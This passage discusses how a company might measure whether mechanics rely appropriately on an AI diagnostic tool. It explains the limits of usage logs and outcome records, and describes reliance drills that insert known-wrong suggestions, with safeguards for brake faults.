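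Logs usually can't show whether people relied on the AI appropriately, because they don't record which answer was right. If people accept the first answer 78% of the time and it is right 70% of the time, they might be accepting 90% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, or 78% of both. In the second case they accept right and wrong answers equally often, but the logs look the same. Logs also don't show what people would have decided without the AI.

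The company can fill part of this gap by linking the logs to outcomes, such as whether the car comes back with the same problem. Those records are incomplete because some drivers go to another garage, and a needless repair often brings no complaint. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) suggests changing the quality of the AI's advice, or the default suggestion about whether to follow it, to see how people respond. A drill could put a fault known to be wrong at the top of a few lists and count how many mechanics accept it. For brake faults, the company would have to use practice cases or reveal the error before anyone touches the car.
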